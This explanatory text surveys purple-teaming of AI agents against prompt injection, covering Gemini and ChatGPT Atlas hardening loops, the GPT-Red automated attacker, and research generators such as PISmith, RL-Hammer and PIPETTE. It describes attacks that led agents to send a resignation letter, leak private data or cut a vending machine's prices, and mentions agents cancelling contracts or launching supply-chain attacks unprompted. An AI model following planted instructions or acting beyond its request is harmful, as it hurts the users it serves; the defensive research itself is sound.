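In purple-teaming, attackers and defenders share what they see during the exercise, whereas a traditional red team attacks without warning and reports at the end. When an attack gets past an intent check, the defenders can use it only if someone tells them about it, shows them how to reproduce it, and stays to see whether the fix works.

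### From coloured teams to retraining

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) gave the purple team an ongoing role in building machine-learning systems. The team works with the red and blue teams, derives possible defences from each attack, and keeps the model robust as it changes. An orange team looks after processes and staff training, and a green team builds the lessons into new models.

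Meta borrowed the name from purple-teaming in December 2023 for Purple Llama, a collection of openly licensed safety tools for developers. The first release included CyberSec Eval, which measures how often a model suggests insecure code or helps with a cyberattack, and Llama Guard, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains the name by saying that developers need both attack and defence, but it doesn't describe developers using failures found by CyberSec Eval to improve Llama Guard. The project initially had little to do with agents. Willison (2023) found only one mention of prompt injection, in a 27-page guide that wrongly described it as an attempt to get round content restrictions.

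*Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) applied red, blue, green and purple teaming to language models under the name "chroma teaming". The title of another 2024 paper, *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, linked purple teaming to retraining the model. He et al. use the term in that narrower sense and describe pairing automated attacks with retraining as common industry practice.

### What is different about an agent

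The first difficulty is that an agent may resist an injection on one run and follow it on the next. If an injection works one time in ten, testers need 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that people found the first successful injections against Gemini, Google's main language model, by hand. Manual testing soon couldn't keep up with the varying results and the pace of new versions.

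Attacks also come in ordinary language, so an attacker can reword an injection that fails. A conventional exploit often depends on a particular flaw and stops working once that flaw is fixed. Failed attacks are also hard to score. Gemini often sent the attacker a message with a placeholder instead of the stolen data, and Shi, Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether such an attack was close to working.

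A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but the best fix for an agent may be to retrain its model, which can change how the agent behaves on tasks unrelated to the attack. For example, it might refuse to open invoices at all. The teams therefore have to retest ordinary tasks after every repair, even when the original fault was small.

### One cycle on the electricity-bill agent

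Suppose a company offers the agent that pays electricity bills, and its red and blue teams spend a week on it together. The work might divide up like this:

| Step | Who does it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Product owner and both teams | What the attacker may control, and which outcomes must never happen |
| Attack in a sandbox | Red team | Full logs, with the versions of the model, prompt and check |
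| See which control noticed | Blue team | A list of what each safeguard did in each run |
| Find the cause | Both teams | A short written explanation |
| Change the check or the model | Blue team | A change that names the attack it answers |
| Repeat the attack with variations | Red team | Success rates before and after |
| Test ordinary tasks | A tester from neither team | Counts of false blocks and unfinished tasks |
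| Keep the case | Whoever maintains the agent | A regression test, which developers rerun after each later change |

Whether the teams learn anything from the exercise depends largely on its scope. If the red team may rewrite the system prompt, it will nearly always win, and the teams won't learn how the agent handles an email from a stranger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) typically let their automated attacker change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and give it no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. For the electricity bill, the teams might let the attacker send emails and alter the attached invoice.

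The list of forbidden outcomes should contain events that software can check for in a fake bank or mailbox, such as money arriving in an unapproved account. It should also include outcomes that can happen without an attacker, such as a cancelled contract.

The red team then plants a false change-of-account notice in the invoice and runs the task 50 times, with different mailboxes and differently worded requests. Say the agent pays the wrong account in 12 runs. The blue team looks at what each safeguard did in those 12. Perhaps an injection detector flagged the invoice in five of them, but only in a log that nobody reads. The intent check approved all 12 payments because a payment was in the plan. The confirmation screen showed the amount but not the payee. A report that gave only the attack's success rate would not have revealed any of these three separate faults.

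Finding the cause takes more judgement. If the teams blame the wording of the notice, they will write a filter for that wording, and the next attacker will use other words. A better explanation is that the system has no way to check which account is right. The blue team can therefore make the system compare each account number with those the user has paid before, show the payee on the confirmation screen, and ask the user about any new account. A company that rents its model from another developer may be unable to retrain it, so changes like these may be the only ones it can make.

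The red team now repeats the 50 runs. Even if none succeeds, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the repeat only covers an attack the blue team has already seen. It is more important to test variations, so the red team might put the notice in a separate email or send a complete fake invoice from a supplier the user has never paid. The fake invoice will reach the confirmation screen, where a hurried user may approve it. The teams should record that as a remaining risk rather than a repaired fault.

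Meanwhile, the tester who belongs to neither team runs a batch of genuine bills, including one from a new supplier and one from a supplier that really has changed banks. If the agent asks users about every third bill, they will start approving bills without reading them, and the repair will have made things worse.

The regression test should store the attacker's goal and the location of the planted text, and use new wording for that text on each run. A test that keeps only the original text can continue to pass long after it has stopped measuring anything, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini.

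### Google DeepMind's loop for Gemini

Google DeepMind's Security and Privacy Research team protects the company's models from deliberate attacks (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the published tests, a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, in one conversation, then asks Gemini in a later one to summarise an email or a calendar entry. That email or entry contains an injection meant to make Gemini send the private detail to the attacker.

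Shi, Lin and colleagues built four automated attackers. Actor-Critic has one model propose injections while another suggests improvements. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores branching rewrites and drops the weak ones. Beam Search adds random fragments of text. Linear Generation turns successful injections into thousands of varied examples for training. The researchers judged each injection by how often it worked on 500 conversations the attacker had not seen. In every setting, at least one attacker succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of conversations, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

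They then used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated a large set of artificial conversations with different tools, users' aims and kinds of private data.
2. The automated attackers produced injections that worked, and the team inserted them into the conversations.
3. To get a good response to each attack, the team gave Gemini an extra warning not to reveal private information, and kept the runs in which the attack failed.
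4. A separate model compared each of those responses with the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text. The team discarded any response that didn't carry out the request.
5. They fine-tuned Gemini on the remaining examples and also trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

Step 4 is an intent check, but the team used it to choose the model's training data, before any user saw the product.

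The training data included attacks that misused email but left out the calendar tool, so the team could test whether what the model learned also applied there. The table gives the success rates of new attacks adapted to each model.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
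| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Most of the drop came from Beam Search, whose random fragments look nothing like normal text. The training helped much less against attacks in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the training less effective here, since a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to attack.

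When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They write that without fresh attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The warning from step 3, a few sentences in the prompt, was a strong defence by itself. With it, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning lowered the success rate far more than retraining did in that test. But it would get in the way of a user who wants Gemini to share private data with somebody, and Shi, Lin and colleagues think it may be overfitted to their simple scenario.

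Shi, Lin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used the same attack methods in training and testing, so they can't say how well Gemini would resist a different one. Their published attacks aim at a single extra tool call and mostly use text. They found no noticeable loss of general ability, and cite Gemini 2.5's score on a public leaderboard. That score is weak evidence that the agent still follows legitimate instructions in an email, the skill this training is most likely to damage.

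*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a problem that needs continual work. According to a summary of the post on daily.dev, Google now collects attacks from its own human and automated red teams, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public sources. It catalogues the attacks, uses them to generate synthetic training data, and retrains both its detectors and Gemini. The summary also mentions fixed rules on which tools can follow one another. These measures are broader than the 2025 loop, in which the main fix was to the model.

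### OpenAI's loop for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click and type on a user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a security update after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. In OpenAI's published example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent read a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

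OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that is a language model OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. This gives it an advantage over real attackers outside the company, who can't see the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

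The defenders use each attack they discover in two ways. They train the agent further, prioritizing attacks it currently fails to resist. Every Atlas user received the newly trained version. They also study the record of the attack for weaknesses in monitoring, in the safety instructions that accompany each task, or in other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees a real attacker using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same process.

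The account doesn't give the attacks' success rate before and after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent recognised the planted email and warned the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. One repaired example shows that the loop ran to the end, but not how much safer Atlas became. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, called this kind of training only part of the picture.

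OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with all their email.

### An attacker that trains against many defenders

OpenAI published far more detail in July 2026, when it announced GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack several other models while those models learned to resist. GPT-Red gets a reward when a valid attack succeeds. A defender gets one when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it gets no reward for simply stopping. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to look for new ones.

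In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths made it probe each one for its particular weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried its successful attacks on the other models, many failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace et al., 2026) reports that its trained attacker found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of that gap comes from practice against the target. GPT-5.5 without the special training roughly matched the humans when it had one attempt and no access to the target, and did much better once it could test its drafts. The paper adds that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

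GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said in July that new safeguards were being tested.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on these attacks. When the competition scenarios were rerun, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, using material held out of training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept all programming tasks out of the robustness training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests. Some of the failures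 are grading errors, but the results still suggest that a determined attacker with a new approach would succeed fairly often. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities.

The work continues after release. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it runs automated red-teaming throughout deployment, and that when someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, add a mitigation and test again. These steps match the later part of the cycle in the electricity-bill example, but for a different kind of attack.

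### Smaller automated loops

Two papers from 2026 show simpler versions. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, an attacking model and a defending model take turns learning while the other stays fixed. During the defender's turn, a share α of its practice requests are attacks and the rest are ordinary. On an attack, its reward is 1 − A, where A is the attacker's score. If α were 1, a model that refused everything would earn a perfect score. The ordinary requests, which have their own reward, remove the incentive to refuse everything.

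*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes a "purple-teaming iteration" in which a program attacks a model, the researchers use the results to fine-tune a small add-on to the model, and the program attacks again. The benefit varied widely by model. On IBM's Granite, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 34% and 76%, depending on the test. On Qwen, it fell from between 49% and 91% to between 8% and 31%. On Llama, it fell by at most three percentage points, although the attacker needed two to four times as many attempts.

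Fine-tuning Granite also increased its false alarms. Before fine-tuning, the model caught 146 of 400 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8 of 400 harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 397 and wrongly flagged 26. The false alarm rate more than tripled, from 2% to 6.5%, but precision (the share of flags that are correct) fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, because half the prompts in the test were harmful, far more than in ordinary use.

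In both loops the defenders can change only the model. A team working on a whole agent has more options. For the changed payee, looking up past payments is probably a better fix than fine-tuning.

### Can a joint team judge its own work?

A red team that helps design a repair has a reason to want it to succeed, and it will naturally test the cases it had in mind when it suggested the repair. Google DeepMind's loop has a version of this problem because the same attack methods produced both the training data and the final test. The team partly made up for this by keeping the calendar tool out of training, which is how it found the 94.6% figure. The training would have looked much better if the team had tested only with email.

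Outside testing is another safeguard, but it isn't always neutral. In the Trajectory Labs test, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic commissioned, injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at higher rates than in OpenAI's own exercise. The scenarios differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a customer would want to see both.

It still makes sense for the teams to work together. OpenAI's attacker is effective partly because it can read the defender's reasoning, and the blue team in the electricity-bill example could find the unread log only because it had the red team's runs. A sensible arrangement is for the joint team to find and repair faults, then for people who had no part in the repair and don't know what it was to run the final test.

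It is also unclear what counts as purple-teaming. Purple Llama used the label and offered tools for both attackers and defenders, but its launch described no loop between them. OpenAI calls the Atlas work a "rapid response loop", and it may be closer to purple-teaming than much of what is sold under that name. A useful distinction comes from He and colleagues. Researchers who only want to measure an attack discard the attacks produced during training and test the finished attacker, while defenders in purple-teaming keep every successful attack because each one can help them make a repair. A buyer can ask a vendor for a record that connects an attack to a change, a repeat of the attack, and a test of ordinary tasks. A vendor that can produce only a list of successful attacks has done red-teaming.

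Automated attackers and defenders may also overlook the same things when they come from the same model. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and helped train that model's successor. He and colleagues start their attacker from the same model it will attack. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender. That paper offers some reassurance, because an attacker trained alone drifted towards a few themes, while one trained against a changing defender kept more variety. But this variety is no evidence about the attacks a model never produces, and human testers and paid reports from outsiders remain the obvious way to find those.

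The most serious gap comes from the goals people set. Both companies' automated attackers succeed by planting something that makes the agent misbehave. When an agent cancels the electricity contract on its own initiative, no attacker is involved, so these loops are unlikely to produce the case, let alone train against it. The teams would have to write such tests themselves. For example, they could raise the price on a genuine invoice, give the agent the means to cancel, and count how often it does. AISI found GPT-6 Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks with tests of this kind, in which nobody tried to mislead the model.

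## Does finding more successful attacks lead to a better defence?

He and colleagues tested whether an automated attacker with more successes supplies better data for retraining an agent to resist attacks. In three of four comparisons between two attackers, the agent was easier to hijack after retraining on attacks from the one with more successes. The opposite would seem more likely, because each success exposes a weakness, so more successes should give the training more weaknesses to repair.

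They attribute this partly to repetition. Suppose a red team hands over 1,000 injections that made the electricity-bill agent pay the wrong account, and 990 of them claim that the user's task is already finished. An agent trained on this collection may learn to ignore that one claim but remain vulnerable to every other strategy for overriding the user's request. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment was small and other explanations fit too.

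### The two attack generators

Both attackers are language models that learn to write injections through reinforcement learning. For each attacker's goal, the generator writes a group of injections. Software runs each one against the target and gives a reward r of 1 if the agent carries out the goal, or 0 if it doesn't. The training then compares each reward with the group's average μ, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

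A = (r − μ) / σ

The generator becomes more likely to write injections with a positive A and less likely to write those with a negative one. If one injection in a group of eight succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so the generator learns nothing from that group. This happens most of the time at first if the target is well defended.

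Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced the older generator, RL-Hammer, in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They trained it against an easy target and a well-defended one together, with partial reward for breaking either. On InjecAgent, its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o. That is close to the practical maximum, because GPT-4o completed the attackers' tasks only 63% of the time even when the user openly asked for them.

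*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the shortage of successes differently. While successes are rare, it rewards the attack generator for varying its text and gives each success more weight. Both adjustments weaken as attacks start to succeed. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, PISmith had an average single-attempt success rate of 87% across 13 sets of text tasks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer. Yin and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, but on the published figures PISmith looks like the obvious choice for anyone collecting attacks.

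### Four comparisons

He and colleagues compared the two generators as suppliers of training data:

1. Each generator attacked an undefended agent on AgentDyn's 560 task pairs (a user's task combined with an attacker's). The researchers kept every injection that worked.
2. They retrained the agent on each collection in two ways. For imitation, they recorded what the agent did with clean data and trained it to do the same when the data contained an injection. For reinforcement learning, the agent attempted the attacked tasks itself, and got a reward only if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
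3. They attacked each retrained agent with three methods that neither generator uses. ChatInject is a static attack. TAP and a genetic search, which keeps a pool of injections and alters the promising ones, could each make around 250 attempts per task.
4. They tested on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and recorded the worst case, meaning the highest of the three attack success rates.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training task pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were almost level, with 27.32% and 1,783 injections for PISmith and 25.18% and 1,671 for RL-Hammer. The retrained agents did as follows:

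| Agent and retraining | Worst case, RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst case, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the better defence only for Qwen3-4B with imitation. But that result and both Llama results differ by only one or two tasks out of 40, so they are practically ties. The evidence that more successes can make a defence worse therefore comes from the top row, where 19 tasks were hijacked against 11, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out. If the two agents had faced independent samples of 40 tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

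These results suggest that PISmith's extra attacks did little good, though they are only weak evidence that the attacks did harm. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many task pairs and supplied two-thirds more injections, but neither form of retraining gave a clearly safer agent. If successful attacks made good training data, we would expect a visible improvement.

### Same strategy, different words

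Reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever works, and both generators were designed with this in mind. PISmith's bonus for varied text is meant to prevent the repetition, but it shrinks as the success rate rises, so it encourages less exploration once the generator has found something that works. The bonus also depends on how predictable the generator's next words are, which has little to do with whether the injection uses a new strategy.

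Wen and colleagues found that without any reward for variety, RL-Hammer tended to settle on a single pattern for every goal. They then added rewards for variety, but the generator scored well on these without changing its approach. When they rewarded low word overlap between injections, the overlap score fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and every attack still worked. They read the injections and found that the generator had changed capital letters and swapped words. When they rewarded differences in meaning, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about), it put an irrelevant question in front of the same attack.

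Measures like these compare whole texts, and much of each text is task details. An injection that targets the electricity payment contains an account number and one that targets the inbox contains an email address, so they look quite different even if both claim that the user's task is finished. Sorting each injection into a single category doesn't work well either, because one injection can combine several strategies.

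Wen and colleagues also noticed that RL-Hammer settled on different strategies when trained from different random seeds, so a simple remedy might be to train the generator several times and pool the results. This would be a useful baseline for the more complicated remedy that He and colleagues propose, but they don't include it in their comparison.

### How PIPETTE-Red rewards new strategies

PIPETTE-Red, the attacking half of PIPETTE, keeps a dictionary of the strategies it has already found and pays the generator extra for successful attacks that the dictionary doesn't explain. It builds the dictionary in three steps:

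1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy, quotes the passage that uses it, and explains how the passage redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. Another model turns each explanation into an embedding.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of strategies that can be combined to rebuild all the explanations.

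The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. Let X be a table with one column for each explanation's embedding, D a table with one column for each strategy, and Γ the weights that say how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The algorithm chooses D and Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt explanations are from the real ones. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, and a larger α pushes more of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. PIPETTE-Red's dictionary has 32 columns. A language model names and describes each one, and the system merges near-duplicates.

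Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the dictionary has two strategies, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0). An attack with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) is a mixture of known strategies, 0.8 d₁ + 0.6 d₂. An attack at (0, 0, 1) is new, because no mixture of d₁ and d₂ reproduces any part of it.

Real embeddings are less tidy, and a new strategy usually gets some weight on loosely related old ones. PIPETTE-Red therefore uses the weights only to select the five most relevant strategies. A language model, the grader, then rates from 1 to 5 how completely these explain the attack. Rescaling the rating to a range from 0 to 1, and averaging if there are several records, gives the explainability score E. The coverage reward is

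coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Without S, the generator could earn the reward by writing nonsense, which no known strategy explains.

PIPETTE-Red works out A separately for the success reward and the coverage reward, then adds the two with half weight on coverage. Suppose the generator writes six injections for one goal. Two succeed with a fully explained strategy, one succeeds with a strategy that the grader rates 2 out of 5 (E = 0.25), and three fail:

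| Injections | Success reward | Coverage reward | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar successes | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| One success with a new strategy | 1 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| Three failures | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

Without the coverage reward, all three successes would have scored 1. With it, the new strategy gets almost three times as much encouragement as the familiar one, which still earns something because it works. (There is also a small reward for correct formatting, which makes no difference here if all six have it.)

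The generator soon stops getting a reward for the new strategy, because PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding records that the old version explained poorly. It also keeps the earlier records, so the generator can't get the reward again by returning to an old strategy.

### Results with the new attacks

PIPETTE-Red also succeeded more often than either of the other generators. It found working injections for 70.54% of the training task pairs on Qwen3-4B (8,299 injections) and 41.07% on Llama (2,112 injections). Agents trained on its attacks had the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings. The table also gives benign utility after training on each collection. Before retraining, benign utility was 61.86% for Qwen3-4B and 40.21% for Llama.

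| Agent and retraining | Worst case, PIPETTE-Red's attacks | Benign utility, RL-Hammer's attacks | Benign utility, PISmith's attacks | Benign utility, PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 54.64% | 60.82% | 59.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 2.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% | 58.76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 29.90% | 25.77% | 35.05% |
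| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 5.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% | 29.90% |

This is a stronger result than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer. Across the four settings, the worst attack hijacked a total of 15 tasks with PIPETTE-Red's data, 33 with RL-Hammer's and 43 with PISmith's. Each setting uses the same 40 tasks, so these totals don't come from 160 independent tests, but the direction is the same in every setting.

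The benign utility figures are evidence that PIPETTE-Red's data did not make agents safer only by making them do less. Some retrained agents did complete far fewer ordinary tasks than before. Llama, retrained by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, completed only 15 of 97. PIPETTE-Red's data made agents safer, and agents retrained on it completed more ordinary tasks than those retrained on the other collections, except in one setting, where they completed one fewer. All 12 retrained agents still completed fewer tasks than before retraining. He and colleagues avoid this loss with a fuller retraining method that teaches the agent to check its own actions and scores the individual tokens it writes.

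### Was variety the cause?

He and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a lack of variety is the only reason for the differences. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest as well as the most varied, so the number of successful attacks may also have helped. But size can't easily explain all the differences, because PISmith's collection for Qwen3-4B was nearly as large and did much worse.

The generators also sampled tasks differently. At each training step, RL-Hammer and PISmith sampled four task pairs and wrote many injections for each, while PIPETTE-Red sampled 12 and wrote six for each. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red therefore sampled each of the 560 pairs about five times on average, and the other two generators sampled each less than twice. The agent may have learned more from PIPETTE-Red's attacks because they came from a wider range of tasks, whatever strategies they used. To separate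 the effect of tasks from that of strategies, researchers could train agents on equally large collections of attacks, drawn from the same tasks, that differ only in how many strategies they contain.

The explainability score provides the best direct evidence for repetition. He et al. built dictionaries from each generator's successful attacks at successive points in training, then tested how well those dictionaries explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the generators had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60. On Llama, the scores were 0.35 for RL-Hammer and 0.77 for PIPETTE-Red. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two dictionaries and in places drifted downwards.

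That downward drift is odd, because each dictionary drew on all the successful attacks so far, and adding attacks to a collection can't remove a strategy from it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the calculation. If so, a low score may mean that duplicates have displaced a rare strategy from the 32 columns, even though it is still in the training data. The score would then reflect how much PISmith repeated itself and be a poor measure of how many strategies it had found.

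The score also depends on a grader that nobody has checked against human judgement, which is some cause for concern. When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for differences in meaning, a language model judge gave its injections a similarity of only 0.01, but people who read them saw the same attack each time. PIPETTE-Red's grader should be harder to mislead because it also reads the extracted explanation of the strategy. It would still be worth having a person grade a few hundred attacks by hand to see how often the two agree.

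Even a reliable score would cover only the ways an injection can override the user's request. A red team that relied on it alone could report excellent coverage and still miss the convincing fake invoice and the cancelled contract.

### Earlier evidence from jailbreak research

The idea that variety matters comes from work on jailbreaks. He and colleagues took their dictionary method and explainability score from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which breaks jailbreak prompts down into recurring strategies. They cite the paper as evidence that a model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks depends on the variety of the attacks it trained on, not only their number.

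In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that existing generators, even with explicit rewards for novelty, either repeated a small set of similar prompts or produced varied prompts that didn't work. They instead used a GFlowNet, which learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first, while a GFlowNet is trained to produce them 36%, 32% and 32% of the time.

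Lee and colleagues then trained models to refuse the attacks they had collected. These models also resisted attacks from other generators, and did no worse on other tasks. Working independently, and with a different way of producing varied attacks, He and colleagues report the same kind of benefit for agents. But Lee and colleagues trained their models to refuse toxic requests, and an agent needs to do more than refuse, so the finding that performance on other tasks didn't drop may not apply to agents.

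Producing varied attacks remains difficult. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are themselves prone to unstable training and repetition, particularly when the reward is noisy, as it often is in red-teaming. This is partly because a GFlowNet has to estimate the total reward of all possible attacks to turn rewards into probabilities. The total is 2.5 in the example above, but nobody can add it up for real text. *Stable-GFlowNet* removes the need for the total by comparing attacks in pairs, and reports more varied and more successful attacks as a result.

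Help Net Security recommends that a company buying a tested agent ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered, since a count of successful attacks mostly measures how busy the red team was. That is a better question, but the answer depends on who decides whether two attacks use the same technique. A vendor whose tool counts rewordings as new techniques could report a high number. The buyer should also ask how the agent did against an attack method not used in its training, because that result doesn't depend on how anyone counts techniques.

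## Can an agent be trained to check its own actions against the request?

Most intent checks run outside the agent, in software or a second model. Developers can also train the agent to compare each tool call with the user's request in the reasoning it writes before making the call. He and colleagues do this in PIPETTE-Blue, the half of PIPETTE that retrains the agent on attacks collected by the other half.

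The agent has already read the invoice, so it has facts that an isolated checker lacks, and it needs no second model while it works. But if it reasons badly, or reasons well and still writes the wrong call, nothing outside the agent stops the call from running. *AdvEvo-MARL*, a paper on multi-agent systems, describes a similar trade-off. An agent checking only itself often can't detect harm that builds up across several agents. An outside guard adds overhead, and an attacker who compromises the guard leaves the whole system exposed.

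### Earlier ways of training resistance

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of privilege. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and treats a violation as more serious when it overrides a higher level.

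A hierarchy helps only if there is a conflict, as when an email tells the agent to forward the inbox and the user doesn't want that. If the user asks the agent to "pay the bill from the invoice", a notice that the electricity supplier has changed banks doesn't conflict with the request, so the model has no reason under the hierarchy to distrust the notice.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, put outside data in a separately marked part of the input and train the model to ignore instructions there:

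1. They take an ordinary request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and insert an unrelated instruction into the data.
2. The original model answers the recipe request without the inserted instruction. This is the preferred answer.
3. It also answers the inserted instruction alone. This is the rejected answer.
4. They train the model on the combined text so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

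The results of this training depend heavily on where the inserted instruction is placed. When it always came at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if the user had written it. In one test, a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and it returned an empty answer. It completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. After Chen and colleagues moved about half of the insertions to the beginning, it completed 84.5%. Static attacks on this version succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the model without this training.

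Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to training that scores each answer as a whole. In one of their examples, a user wants an explanation of biodiversity, and the data contains an instruction to add a sentence about winter. The Meta-SecAlign model explains biodiversity correctly and then adds the sentence, and a single score for that answer can't reward the explanation while penalizing the addition.

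SecOPD scores each token instead. The model in training writes an answer from the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same input without the injection, rates every token of it:

token score = log p(token, clean input) − log p(token, attacked input)

Suppose the first word of the planted sentence has a probability of 60% with the injection and 0.1% without it. Its score is about −6.4, so the training strongly discourages it. A word of the real explanation that is equally likely in both cases scores 0.

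Peng and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They used PISmith to train a separate attacker against each version and allowed ten tries per case:

| Training | Adaptive attack success on text tasks | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| One reward for the whole answer | 61.2% | 82.5% |
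| SecOPD, Peng and colleagues | 9.0% | 90.7% |

A newer method, *SecPO* (2026), adds adversarial training. On the same base model, the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time.

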